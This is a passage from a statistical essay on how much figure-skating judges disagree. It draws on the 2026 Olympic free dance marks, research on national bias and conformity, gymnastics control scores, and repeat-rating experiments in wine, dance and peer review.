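Very small changes in the marks would have changed the result. When every judge raises or lowers a component mark by one step (a quarter point), the total changes by half a point. If every judge had given the French couple one step less on two of the three components, the Americans would have won the free dance by 0.03. If every judge had given one step less on all three, the French couple would have lost the gold medal.

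The judges' leads in the table have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If these nine are typical of the judges the ISU might have appointed, a second panel of nine would have had roughly one chance in three of reversing the order. That estimate treats Judge 1's lead as ordinary noise. If that lead came from bias, the result is weaker evidence of how much noise there is.

The judges agreed much more closely about the field as a whole. All nine ranked the two leading couples in their top three. Across the 20 couples, the average correlation between two judges' totals is about 0.91, in line with the figure from Lockwood and colleagues. The judges' totals share the same base values, but this raises the correlation only a little, because the base values differed by only about four points between couples, while the final scores differed by almost 38.

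For the ten couples who finished fourth to thirteenth, the average correlation is about 0.30. Splitting the variance of the totals into parts shows why:

| | All 20 couples | Places 4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 104 | 4.3 |
| Variance from severity | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Variance from private standard and occasion noise | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Average correlation between two judges | 0.91 | 0.30 |
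| Pairs that two judges order alike, by the formula | 86% | 60% |
| Reliability of the nine judges' average | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The noise is nearly the same in both columns, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for the whole field and 3.3 for the middle ten. The columns differ mainly in the spread of quality, so these real marks show range restriction.

The marks for Marjorie Lajoie and Zachary Lagha of Canada, who finished ninth in the free dance, show what 0.30 means for one couple. Judge 6's marks would have given them 127.96 points and fourth place, while Judge 9's would have given them 116.15 points and thirteenth place. Judge 7, the strictest on the panel, scored them lower still, at 112.19. Strictness explains little of the gap between Judges 6 and 7, because their totals for this couple differed by 15.8 points, while their average totals over all 20 couples differed by only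 2.7.

Severity accounted for about 1% of the variance in this free dance, far below the 10% that Huang and Foote found in the singles events of 2004. The two figures come from different disciplines and scales, so they don't show that judges have become more uniform. Most of the differences among these nine judges were specific to particular couples.

### Whether judges agree more about the best skaters

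One sheet can't show whether noise is the same at every level of skating. The largest study of this question, *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), compared eight sports that use panels of judges. Its skating data covers 5,076 performances and 228,420 marks from international events between January 2013 and August 2017. That is exactly 45 marks per performance, which fits nine judges each giving the five component scores used at the time, so the skating result seems to concern component scores and not GOE.

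The method needs a control score to stand in for the correct mark. Heiniger and Mercier use the panel's median because one biased or careless judge can hardly move it. They subtract the median from each judge's mark and call the difference that judge's error. Next they group the errors by control score, so that all errors for performances with a median of 7.50, for example, are in one group, and calculate each group's standard deviation. Finally they fit a quadratic curve to those standard deviations, giving more weight to control scores with more data.

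The median has drawbacks as a control score. It moves with any bias that most of the panel shares, so a judge who resisted the bias appears to be in error. Heiniger and Mercier acknowledge that a poor result on one performance may only mean that the judge was out of consensus. Each judge's mark also helps determine the median, which makes the errors look slightly smaller than they are, by about 3% for nine independent judges whose marks follow a bell curve.

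Heiniger and Mercier found that judges' errors shrank as performances approached perfection in skating and every other sport they studied except dressage. Looney had noticed the same pattern in skating marks in 2004. Heiniger and Mercier suggest that outstanding performances contain fewer faults to deduct for, which leaves judges fewer chances to differ. This explanation fits gymnastics, where judges subtract points for faults, better than it fits skating's component scores, because a mark for presentation is not a list of deductions.

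Another possible explanation is the scale itself, because no component score can exceed 10. If the median is 10, at least five of the nine judges must have given exactly 10, whatever they would have given on a longer scale. Heiniger and Mercier call this a "mathematical truism" when they discuss a few near-perfect dressage scores, but it applies to skating as well. A scale with limits at both ends would also tend to produce the most disagreement in the middle. Santos, Santos and Vinícius (2022), in *Intrinsic Judgment Error in Men's Championship World Surf League*, found that pattern in 20,475 surfing scores.

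The limit of 10 would by itself make judges' marks agree much more closely at the very top of the scale, but would have almost no effect half a point below. Suppose that judges' opinions of a programme follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 marks, and that any judge who would go above 10 gives 10 instead. If the typical opinion is exactly 10, the standard deviation of the marks drops to 0.15. It is 0.22 if the typical opinion is 9.75, and nearly 0.25 if it is 9.50.

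The Olympic free dance provides a small test. These are the standard deviations of the nine judges' component scores, pooled within three groups of couples:

| Free dance placing | Average component score | Standard deviation among judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 9.61 | 0.17 |
| 4 to 13 | 8.86 | 0.25 |
| 14 to 20 | 7.80 | 0.32 |

The pattern matches Heiniger and Mercier's. The limit of 10 can't have caused the drop from 0.32 to 0.25, because a score of 8.86 is more than four standard deviations below it. Nor does the limit fully explain the medallists' smaller spread. With noise of 0.25 and an average of 9.61, it would reduce the spread to about 0.24, but the actual figure is 0.17. So judges seem to agree more closely about better skaters, at least on components. This is only one event, though, and one couple near the bottom, whose composition marks ranged from 6.50 to 8.25, has a large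 effect. Without that couple, the last figure in the table would be 0.29.

Judges may also compress the scale themselves. A judge who reserves 10 for near-perfect skating will crowd excellent couples between 9.25 and 9.75, well before the rules require it. In both the free dance sheet and the eight-sport study, this would look the same as better agreement.

GOE marks reach the limit far more often. Of the 81 GOE marks the French couple received, 41 were +5, the highest possible. All nine judges gave +5 for the couple's choreographic step sequence, and a judge who was more impressed than the others could not have gone higher. Their marks for the couple's synchronised twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns on one foot, ranged from 0 to +4. A study that pooled all these marks would find high agreement about the winners, but much of it would come from elements on which judges had reached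 the top of the scale.

Judges' component scores for the three medal-winning couples were only about half as far apart as their scores for the bottom seven. But the panel's scores for the top two couples were so close that even this smaller disagreement, together with the disagreement over elements, was enough to split the panel five to four on their order.

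## Bias and pressure to conform in skating scores

The spread in a panel's marks can overstate the noise in its judging when some judges favour certain skaters, and understate it when judges feel pressure to match their colleagues.

A single score sheet rarely shows whether a judge was biased or simply disliked a programme. In *Less human, more AI*, Smith (2026) identifies Jezabel Dabouis as the French judge whose marks put the French couple 7.71 points ahead in the 2026 Olympic free dance. Compared with the average of the other eight judges, Dabouis scored the French couple 2.7 points higher and their American rivals 5.2 points lower, so most of the gap came from the marks for the Americans. Marking down rivals would be an unusual form of favouritism in gymnastics. In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) found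 that judges did not mark down the gymnasts ranked just above or below their compatriots. Dabouis may have favoured the French couple or simply disliked the American programme, so researchers have to look for a pattern across many events to detect bias.

### Favouring compatriots

All the judges on a panel see the same performance, so researchers can compare the mark from an athlete's compatriot with the other judges' marks. If compatriots consistently give higher marks, the athletes' ability can't explain the difference. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges favored their compatriots in both figure skating and ski jumping. The size of this bias seemed to vary with the stakes, the scrutiny an event received and how subjective the mark was, which suggests that some of the bias is deliberate.

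In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) measured national bias in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks along a channel of snow. Judges score each run from 0 to 100, and until the 2018/19 season the result was the plain average of five scores. In those years, judges scored skiers from their own country 0.43 points higher than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.58 points higher in women's. Over the whole period studied, the scores for a single run differed by 2.40 points on average, so the bias was at most about a quarter of the ordinary disagreement.

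Freeski then began to drop the highest and lowest scores, as skating does. The compatriot gap fell to −0.10 points for men and 0.21 for women, and Krumer and colleagues no longer found significant favouritism in most of their tests. The spread of scores for each run hardly changed, which suggests that most of it did not come from national bias. The effect of trimming itself is less certain, because the panels also grew from five judges to six or seven and only 12 of the 55 judges worked under both rules.

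Trimming hasn't eliminated bias, partly because a discarded mark can still affect the score. Suppose one of the judges who gave Shun Sato's opening jump a 2 at the Olympics had given it a 5 as a favour. The computer would have dropped the 5 instead of a 4, so the 4 would have counted. Sato would have gained 0.33 points, enough to overtake Stephen Gogolev, who beat him in that segment by 0.17.

### How the rest of the panel responds

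When a judge favors an athlete from the judge's own country, the other judges can cancel that bias or add to it. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) finds that in ski jumping the other four judges mark the athlete down very slightly, so the athlete ends up no better off. In figure skating, the other judges also give a skater higher marks when a compatriot is on the panel, and most of the skater's advantage comes from them.

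In a hypothetical panel of five, one judge adds 0.50 to a compatriot's mark. If each of the other four takes off 0.125, the average stays the same, but the biased judge is now 0.625 above the others. If each of the four adds 0.20 instead, the average rises by 0.26 and the gap shrinks to 0.30. The judges agree more closely in the second case, but the result is less fair. A study that only compared the biased judge with the others would overstate the bias in the first case and understate it in the second. Comparing a skater's scores with and without the skater's compatriot on the panel avoids this error.

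Zitzewitz interprets the pattern in skating as vote trading, in which judges support each other's skaters. Judges could produce a similar pattern by raising their marks slightly to stay close to a colleague they expect to favor a compatriot. But Zitzewitz also found that skaters benefit from having compatriot judges on the panels of other events. Those judges don't mark the skater, so no one could be raising a mark to match theirs, and vote trading across events is the more natural explanation.

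Ski jumping's international federation picks the judges for events like the Olympics and tends to pick the least biased. In skating, the national federations chose the judges and tended to send the most biased. Ski jumping judges therefore had a career reason to limit their bias at smaller competitions. Skating judges were more biased at smaller competitions, and may have felt pressure from their federations to help their own country's skaters.

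### The 2002 pairs event and anonymous marks

The best-known case of pressure on a skating judge is the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics. A Russian pair won gold ahead of a Canadian pair. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said the French skating federation had pressured her to put the Russians higher, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a gold medal as well, and in June 2002 the International Skating Union voted to change the judging system.

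Linacre (2002), in *Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating*, looked for blocs in the marks of all nine judges. If judges work independently, their departures from a Rasch model's predictions should be largely unrelated. The Russian, Ukrainian, French and Polish judges departed from the predictions in similar ways, most clearly in contrast to the Canadian and German judges. The main pattern had an eigenvalue (a measure of its strength) of 3.8, while independent judging should not normally produce one above about 1.4. Linacre accepted that this does not prove collusion. Judges who learned the sport in the same tradition might honestly prefer the same style of skating, which would produce much the same pattern.

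A bloc like this can reduce a panel's average agreement even when its members agree closely with one another. On a panel of nine, a bloc of four contains six pairs of judges, while 20 pairs have one judge inside the bloc and one outside.

After the scandal, the ISU stopped revealing which judge gave which mark. It argued that anonymity would make vote trading harder, because a judge could secretly break a deal. Anonymity also prevented outsiders from checking individual judges' marks, and Zitzewitz found that judging biases grew by about 20% after it was introduced. Bias can still be measured from anonymous marks by comparing scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, which requires only the totals and the panel's nationalities. The 20% increase is weaker evidence about the effect of anonymity alone, because the ISU replaced the whole scoring system at around the same time. Anonymous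 judging ended in 2016, according to DevX.

The new system also added noise by leaving out three of the 12 judges at random. As Zitzewitz points out, the average of the nine remaining marks is the average of all 12 plus a random number. The variance of that number is the variance between judges × (1/9 − 1/12), so its standard deviation is one-sixth of the standard deviation between judges. In the 2026 Olympic free dance, the leads that the nine judges gave one of the top two couples over the other had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If 12 judges had differed that much, the draw would typically have moved the margin by about 0.6 points. The actual margin was 0.97 points. Jay Emerson, a statistics professor at Yale, noticed one event in which the draw changed who won a medal. Better training could not have reduced this noise, but the ISU could remove it completely by counting every judge.

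The ISU apparently responded to Emerson's finding by scrambling the order of the marks on the score sheets. This also made the marks less useful for studying noise, because analysts could no longer track a judge's marks from one skater to the next.

### Marking towards the expected average

Judges' marks are public again, and the ISU also reviews them. According to the ISU, software flags anomalies and an Officials Assessment Commission then decides whether each one was justified. Judges can face sanctions for marks that the commission rejects or for repeated errors. A review like this should catch slips and blatant favouritism. It can also make honest judges wary of giving an unusual mark, since they would have to go through the review even if the commission ended up supporting them.

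A judge who wants to stay close to the panel has to guess what the others will give. One who thinks a programme deserves 8.75 for composition, but expects the others to give about 8.25, may settle on 8.50. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, calls this "outlier aversion bias". Lee followed individual skating judges and found that they adjusted their marks to reach a target level of agreement with the panel. Lee also found, in a natural experiment, that the spread of marks depended on how the sport assessed its judges. This is stronger evidence because a change in assessment should not affect how well judges see or what they like.

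Lee estimated that agreement came with a loss of at least 14% of the information in the marks. That estimate may not apply to today's scoring. *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), a later version of the study, used data from the World Championships of 2001 to 2003, before the present system. It concluded that agreement may not be a good test of whether an evaluation system is valid.

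A simple model shows how judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. Skaters' quality has a variance of 0.30, as does each judge's independent noise, so the marks of two judges who report their own opinions correlate at 0.50. If the judges conform, each instead reports the midpoint between their own opinion and the mark they expect from the panel. They all base that expectation on the skater's reputation, which varies between skaters as much as quality does. Reputation may be unrelated to how well the skater performs today, or it may be a good guide, with a correlation of 0.80.

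| | Own opinion only | Midpoint, reputation unrelated to today's quality | Midpoint, reputation a good guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of one judge with true quality | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of nine judges' average with true quality | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

When reputation is unrelated to quality, the judges agree more and are less accurate. An analyst who had only their marks would calculate from the square-root bound that the panel's average could correlate with quality at up to 0.97, but the correlation is 0.69.

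When a skater's reputation is a good guide, each judge becomes more accurate by relying on it. The panel as a whole still becomes slightly less accurate, because all nine judges share any error in the reputation.

Evidence from other sports is mixed. Cheng and Gonzalez's *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together* describes research in which gymnastics judges adapted their scores to those of their colleagues. In synchronised swimming, judges who learned what the others had given gave scores closer to the average on later performances. However, Krumer and colleagues note that in freeski, an automatic alert for large gaps between scores, introduced in 2019/20, did not reduce the spread. A head judge was already checking for large gaps by hand, so the alert may not have added much pressure.

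### Reputation, starting order and the halo effect

Skating judges can form the same expectation without knowing one another's marks, because they recognise the skaters, know the earlier results, and have all just watched the same jumps.

*The name game*, a University of Ottawa thesis on reputation in skating, divides judging into two phases. A judge first perceives the elements and any errors, then evaluates the merit of the performance. Findlay and Ste-Marie (2004) tested which phase reputation affects by having judges mark skaters whom only some of them knew. Skaters received higher technical marks and better rankings from the judges who knew them. Artistic marks did not differ, nor did the elements and errors the judges identified. Reputation therefore appears to have affected the evaluation phase.

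Reputation made those judges disagree, because only some of them knew each skater. At a World Championships, nearly every judge knows the favourites, so the same bias would not make their scores differ. A country's reputation may matter too. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* summarises research by Waguespack and Salomon that compared sports ranging from track and field, where results depend little on officials, to figure skating, where they depend heavily on them. The research found that countries that persistently dominate a sport benefited from the subjectivity in its judging.

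Starting order can have a similar effect. The order in the second part of a competition depends on results in the first, so it reminds judges who did well, which they are explicitly told to ignore. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, tested whether judges do ignore it with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Skaters who barely made a later starting group have almost the same first scores as skaters who barely missed it, so the difference in earlier skating is too small to explain a jump in marks at the cut-off. Courty concluded that judges systematically rely on the earlier scores, and that this harms the rankings most when the order gives only a coarse signal, such as which group a skater is in. A later start might also change how a person skates, through nerves or a longer wait, and a jump in marks alone would not rule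 that out.

A good technical performance can also raise the component scores, an example of the halo effect. Cheng and Gonzalez examined 208 competitions from the 2018–19 season and used technical scores to predict component scores. In every discipline, the technical score accounted for at least 88.9% of the variance in component scores. The figure was highest in ice dance, at 94.4%, even though ice dance has no jumps. Cheng and Gonzalez take this as evidence of difficulty bias, in which skaters get higher component scores for attempting harder elements.

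Much of that link would exist without a halo effect, because the data runs from beginners to world champions, and someone who can land a quadruple jump usually has better edges and more speed than a beginner. If technical scores in an elite final had only a tenth of the variance, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the 88.9% would drop to about 44%. The same judges also give the grades of execution that count towards the technical score, so a generous judge raises both scores.

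Gymnastics routines receive separate scores for difficulty and execution. According to Cheng and Gonzalez's summary, Morgan and Rotthoff found that gymnasts who attempted harder elements received higher execution scores regardless of how well they performed them. This is better evidence of a halo effect, though an analyst would need an independent measure of execution to be sure.

When all nine judges react to the same spectacular jump, the halo effect raises agreement on the component marks. If only one judge is swayed, agreement between judges falls, but that judge's three component marks still look consistent with one another. Consistency among a judge's own marks is therefore poor evidence that they are reliable.

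### The 2026 reforms

Well before the latest reforms, candidates for the ISU examination needed at least three years on the list of international judges and at least four international competitions in those years. The four-day examination included practical judging, according to Golden Skate's *Mona Adolfsen on being an ISU judge* (2019). A lack of basic training is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement at major events.

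In July 2026 the ISU appointed Emilie Billow, a former member of its technical committee for singles and pairs, as its first Head of Officials for figure skating. The role covers judges' training, evaluation, performance management and appointment to ISU events (ISU, 2026). If it takes real control over appointments away from the national federations, it could give skating judges the incentive Zitzewitz found in ski jumping, where less biased judges had better prospects.

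The same office could also increase the pressure to conform, because it both evaluates judges and influences their careers. If it rewards judges for staying close to the panel, agreement will probably rise whether or not the marks become more accurate. The office could instead compare judges' marks with control scores, which technical committees in gymnastics typically set by reviewing video after a competition, according to Heiniger and Mercier. A judge who disagrees with a mistaken panel can do well against that standard. The reviewers could still make the same mistakes as the panel, especially if they know the skaters and the result.

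The ISU is also introducing computer vision. Six cameras around the rink help determine whether a skater fully rotated a jump and which edge the skater took off from, according to The Star's *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026). The ISU plans to develop the system for singles first, then for pairs and ice dance. It announced in *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) that the tools would support judges from the following season and might gradually become part of formal scoring.

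The cameras mainly help the technical panel, whose calls all nine judges share. Better calls could therefore make results more accurate without making the judges agree more. They would be especially useful because skaters and coaches have almost no way to challenge a call during a competition, as Broken Ice's *The Push for Real Time Score Inquiries in Figure Skating* explains.

| Influence | Effect on measured agreement | Can it be removed? |
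|---|---|---|
| A judge favours a compatriot | Lowers it | Largely, by appointing less biased judges or keeping them off compatriots' events |
| Judges trade votes or form a bloc | Raises it within the bloc, often lowers it across the panel | Partly, through central appointment and named marks |
| Judges mark towards the expected average | Raises it | Partly, by assessing judges against video review instead of the panel |
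| Reputation of a skater or country | Raises it if all the judges know the reputation, lowers it if only some do | Hardly, because judges recognise the skaters |
| Earlier results and starting order | Usually raises it | Partly, with a random starting order, though judges would still know the results |
| Halo from technical to component marks | Raises it if the judges react alike, lowers it if they don't | Partly, by having different judges mark elements and components |
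| Wrong call by the technical panel | Little effect, or raises it | Partly, with cameras and a way to challenge calls |

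## How much disagreement is left when bias is removed

When freeski began trimming its panels' scores, most of the measured favouritism disappeared, but the judges' scores stayed about as far apart as before. Skating judges would probably also keep disagreeing without bias. Training might bring their private standards closer, but it is unlikely to stop a judge from sometimes missing a fault or wavering between two marks.

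To measure the disagreement that remains after bias is removed, researchers need more than a published score sheet. They can have a judge mark the same performance twice, ideally without the judge noticing, or compare the panel's marks with a control score that someone else set without using those marks.

### Marking the same performance twice

The difference between a judge's two marks for one performance contains only occasion noise, because everything else cancels out. Both marks contain that noise, so the variance of the difference is twice the variance of the noise:

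occasion noise = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √2

For example, if the differences between a judge's first and second composition marks had a standard deviation of 0.35, the occasion noise would be 0.25, or one step on the component scale.

No published study seems to have had international skating judges mark the same programmes twice. Such a study would have to use video for at least one of the markings, and a judge might remember the earlier mark. Judges' memories of an athlete's earlier performances can also affect their evaluations, as they did in gymnastics research cited in *Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games*.

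Wine is easier to judge blind than skating. Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008 for *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each panel of four received 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

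The first of these results makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because a tiny change in score can move a wine on the border between silver and gold from one medal to the other. The swings from bronze to gold are harder to explain this way. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, suggested that a judge should count as an expert only if their weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, is at least 0.7. Fewer than 30% of the judges in the 2008 study and a similar one met that standard.

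Those figures show that experienced judges can be much less consistent than their standing suggests, though they don't give an estimate for skating. The wine judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, whereas skating judges' component scores are closest together for the best skaters. Noise measured at one level of quality may therefore be a poor guide to noise at another, and the resulting estimate could be too high in one field and too low in another.

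A small dance experiment is closer to skating. In *Judges’ evaluation reliability changes between identifiable and anonymous performance of hip-hop dance*, Sato and Hopper (2021) filmed ten dancers and had ten judges score each clip twice, in random order, without telling them about the repeats. The reliability of each judge's repeated scores averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Agreement between different judges was also about 0.88, so differences in their personal standards seem to have added almost no disagreement.

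The results for animated versions of the same dances cast some doubt on that reading. When the judges watched a humanoid figure, their scores agreed with each other at 0.93 but with their own repeats at only 0.86. If both numbers compare single scores, the first shouldn't be higher except by chance, because the noise that makes one judge's two scores differ also makes different judges' scores differ. The comparison between judges may have used the average of each judge's two scores, which would remove some of the noise. In that case, private standards would account for about 6% of the variance in the video scores and occasion noise for 12%.

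Even these figures probably overstate how much judges agree in competition. Each of the ten dancers performed one basic bouncing movement, and only five were national prize-winners. A four-minute free dance gives judges far more to disagree about, and the couples in the middle of an Olympic field are much closer in ability.

### Control scores in gymnastics

Gymnastics has the most developed system for checking judges against a control score. The rules precisely define the deductions that execution judges make, so in theory a routine has a correct score.

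While building the statistical part of the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) judge evaluation programme, Heiniger and Mercier found that the technical committees that estimate this score from video use different methods. Between two and seven members review each performance. Some committees talk until they agree on a score, while others take an average. The members may know the judges' marks, and some may be friends with the judges.

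The FIG also didn't have control scores for every performance, so Heiniger and Mercier fitted their model to the median of the panel's marks and any available marks from video reviews. Their data covered 21 competitions from 2013 to 2016 and included 78,696 marks in artistic gymnastics alone. The errors they report are mostly distances from the panel's own consensus, as in their skating data.

As with skating's component scores, the judges' marks were closer together for better performances. An error of 0.3 is therefore more serious on an excellent routine than on a poor one. To compare judges fairly, Heiniger and Mercier divide each error by the typical error at that level:

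marking score = (judge's mark − control score) ÷ typical error at that control score

Suppose the typical error is 0.30 for routines that deserve a 7.0 and 0.10 for those that deserve a 9.0. A judge who is 0.30 too generous has a marking score of 1 on a 7.0 routine and 3 on a 9.0 routine. A judge's overall marking score is the root mean square of the individual scores, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Scores of 1, 1 and 3 give an overall score of 1.91, compared with a plain average of 1.67. A perfect judge would score 0 and a typical judge about 1.0.

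The FIG needs a separate error curve for each apparatus, since the pommel horse is harder to judge than the vault. Heiniger and Mercier also studied artistry judges in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics, and were surprised that their errors were smaller for better performances, in almost the same pattern as those of execution judges.

The typical error, called the "intrinsic judging error variability", includes severity and private standards as well as momentary lapses, so it doesn't measure the noise that would remain after any amount of training. It is also calculated from the judges' own marks. If every judge became less careful and the FIG recalibrated the curve, the typical judge would still score about 1.0.

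The differences between judges are better evidence of how much of the error is avoidable. Heiniger and Mercier found significant differences even in data dominated by judges with the FIG's top qualification. If all the error were unavoidable and affected every judge equally, judges with hundreds of marks would all score near 1.0. Some of the typical judge's error can therefore be avoided, if only by appointing more accurate judges.

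Training or workload may also matter. In artistic gymnastics, female judges were about 15% more accurate than male judges. The men have less training, judge six apparatus rather than four, and evaluate routines with more elements. The gap was smaller in trampoline, where men and women have the same training and task. Heiniger and Mercier also suspect that female judges are selected from a larger pool, because more women than men practise gymnastics.

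Picking the best judges by reputation doesn't seem to work. The FIG gave extra power to hand-picked reference judges, but they were no more accurate than ordinary panel judges. Outside observers and superior juries were no better, and sometimes worse. An organiser who wants a better standard than the panel's consensus probably needs to give reviewers more time and more views of the performance, not just appoint more senior people.

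The marking score can also help separate bias from ordinary noise. The FIG's system flags an error that is both larger than 0.1 and more than twice the typical error multiplied by the judge's overall marking score. If the typical error is 0.10, the system flags a judge with an overall score of 0.6 for an error above 0.12, but flags a judge with a score of 1.5 only for an error above 0.30. A small favour is therefore easier to spot when it comes from an accurate judge. About 5% of marks exceed the threshold. A flag alone doesn't prove bias, so the FIG has to review the video.

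### Performances with a preset level

In the 1970s, psychologists scripted workplace performances for which the correct scores were known. Borman's *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979) describes scripts for eight recruiters and eight managers. Each character had an intended score from 1 to 7 on six or seven aspects of the job, such as organising an interview. The intended scores had an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Actors then performed the scripts on video.

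Fourteen experts rated the tapes: seven practising industrial psychologists and seven graduate students. They studied the scripts and rating scales in advance and had plenty of time to think. Some had written scripts or acted in the tapes, but none rated their own performance. The experts' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with the intended scores. The lowest correlation was 0.42, but each correlation is based on only eight performances, so some would be low by chance.

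Two papers seem to conflict on how well these experts agreed. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* reports a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, while *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings* calls the agreement "far from perfect". Both can be right if 0.97 is the reliability of the average of all 14 experts. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single expert's reliability would then be about 0.70, and two experts would put about 75% of pairs of performances in the same order. If the performances differed as much as the scripts intended, the noise in each expert's ratings had a standard deviation of about one point on the seven-point scale.

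These raters had no compatriots to favour and no career reason to match their colleagues, so bias probably explains little of that noise. But they rated each tape only once, so the figure still combines differences between the raters' own standards with occasion noise, the variation in one rater's scores from one viewing to the next. Better training might have reduced the disagreement.

A preset score also doesn't settle who was right. With a reliability of 0.97, the experts' average could have correlated with the intended scores at up to 0.98, but the actual correlation was 0.91. The gap could come from mistakes the experts shared, or from actors who came across as better or worse than the script intended. Borman ended up using the experts' average as the "true score" for judging other raters, so the control score, which was meant to be independent of any panel, was again a panel average.

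### The double Axel experiment

In a similar test, reported in *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data*, the Japanese researchers Hirosawa, Kato and colleagues (2023) asked three judges and three skaters to give a grade of execution (GOE) to each of 30 double Axel jumps from the women's short programme at the 2019 World Championships. The judges were qualified for regional competitions, and all six participants had passed a skating test that requires the jump. They watched clips of about half a minute or longer, with the music but no commentary or scores.

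*Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences in figure skating*, a later analysis of the experiment, reports that the judges' marks differed from the official GOE by an average of 1.06 steps and the skaters' marks by 0.91. With three people in each group, that difference is too small to show that the skaters were more accurate. The official GOE is itself only the trimmed mean of the nine competition judges' marks, not a score from a careful video review. Because participants had to give whole numbers, even someone who knew every trimmed mean exactly would have missed by about a quarter of a step on average.

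A single participant's reliability was 0.34 among the three regional judges, 0.41 among the skaters and 0.64 among the nine World Championships judges. At those levels, two championship judges would put about 72% of pairs of jumps in the same order, compared with about 61% for two regional judges. Everyone marked the same jumps, so the gap can't be due to one group seeing a narrower range of quality. Experience might explain it, but the championship judges also watched live and had a reason to conform.

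An error smaller than the novices' (about one step) is therefore possible. Hirosawa and colleagues also trained a program on video, tracking data and where the participants looked, and it predicted the official scores more accurately than the participants did. This suggests that some of the gap between the participants' scores and the official ones was avoidable, although a program trained on official scores may also learn the panel's shared biases.

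The participants also marked each jump yes or no on six criteria. On whether the take-off and landing were good, reliability was 0.44 among the judges and 0.37 among the skaters. On whether the jump matched the music, it was close to zero in both groups. The judges were more consistent than the skaters on "effortless throughout", at 0.28 compared with 0.07, but their overall marks were not more consistent, possibly because they saw similar things but weighed them differently.

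### An "irreducible error" for reviewers

Researchers can use academic peer review to study how people weigh criteria. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, score each paper from 1 to 4 for presentation, soundness and contribution, and give it an overall rating from 1 to 10. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) looked for the rule that best predicts the overall rating from the three criterion scores. They assumed only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. They define the irreducible error as the average squared error of the best possible rule.

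They calculated it for about 27,900 human reviews of papers from 2024, and for reviews of the same papers by two language models:

| Reviewer | Irreducible error | Typical size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The human figure still includes the effect of reviewers weighing the criteria differently. If two reviewers give a paper the same three criterion scores, but one cares more about its contribution and the other about its soundness, their overall ratings may differ, and no single rule can predict both from the scores. The conference could reduce that part of the error by telling reviewers how to weigh the criteria. The figure also includes the effect of any good reasons for a rating that the three criteria don't cover.

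On the other hand, the figure leaves out disagreement about the scores for each criterion. One reviewer could give a paper 4 for soundness and another could give it 1. If both then chose the overall rating that the rule predicts from their own scores, their irreducible error would be zero despite their disagreement about soundness. The figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the noise between reviewers.

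Llama's reviews all came from one model, yet they were almost as scattered as those from thousands of people, so a large irreducible error doesn't by itself show that reviewers have different preferences. A reviewer who gave every paper a 6 would have an irreducible error of zero, so a small error doesn't show good judgement either.

Kitch and Shah estimated what would happen at the 2026 conference if every overall rating followed the rule that best fits the reviewers as a group. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of accept-or-reject decisions would change. So a conference could remove much of this "irreducible" error with a formula, though the changed decisions would not necessarily be better.

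### Irreducible under which conditions

The amount of unavoidable noise depends on the conditions in which people judge. Some of it comes from seeing a performance once, at full speed, from one seat. *Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* describes a gymnastics study in which scores were most reliable when judges watched from the front. Another camera could give judges a better view, which training can't do.

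Agreement also depends on how many levels the scale has. *Inter- and intra-rater reliability of two aquatic safety skill assessment tools* compared the same raters' assessments of swimming skills across three sessions. When raters only had to decide whether a swimmer was competent, kappa between sessions ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the skill. With four levels, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. Part of that drop may come from the statistic, because ordinary kappa treats a change of one level as complete disagreement. But a finer scale also gives raters more chances to change their minds.

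Rules can remove almost all noise, as they do when a skater falls on a jump and every judge gives -5. But the judges can then no longer record real differences between falls.

The data aren't enough to measure, even to within a range, how much noise would remain if skating judges were perfectly trained but still worked under present conditions. In the 2026 Olympic free dance, private standards and occasion noise together (along with any bias specific to one judge) had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Nobody knows how much of that was occasion noise. Occasion noise made up about a third of the combined variance when people rated abstract art by their own taste, 60% when they judged how dominant a face looks, and perhaps two-thirds in the hip-hop experiment.

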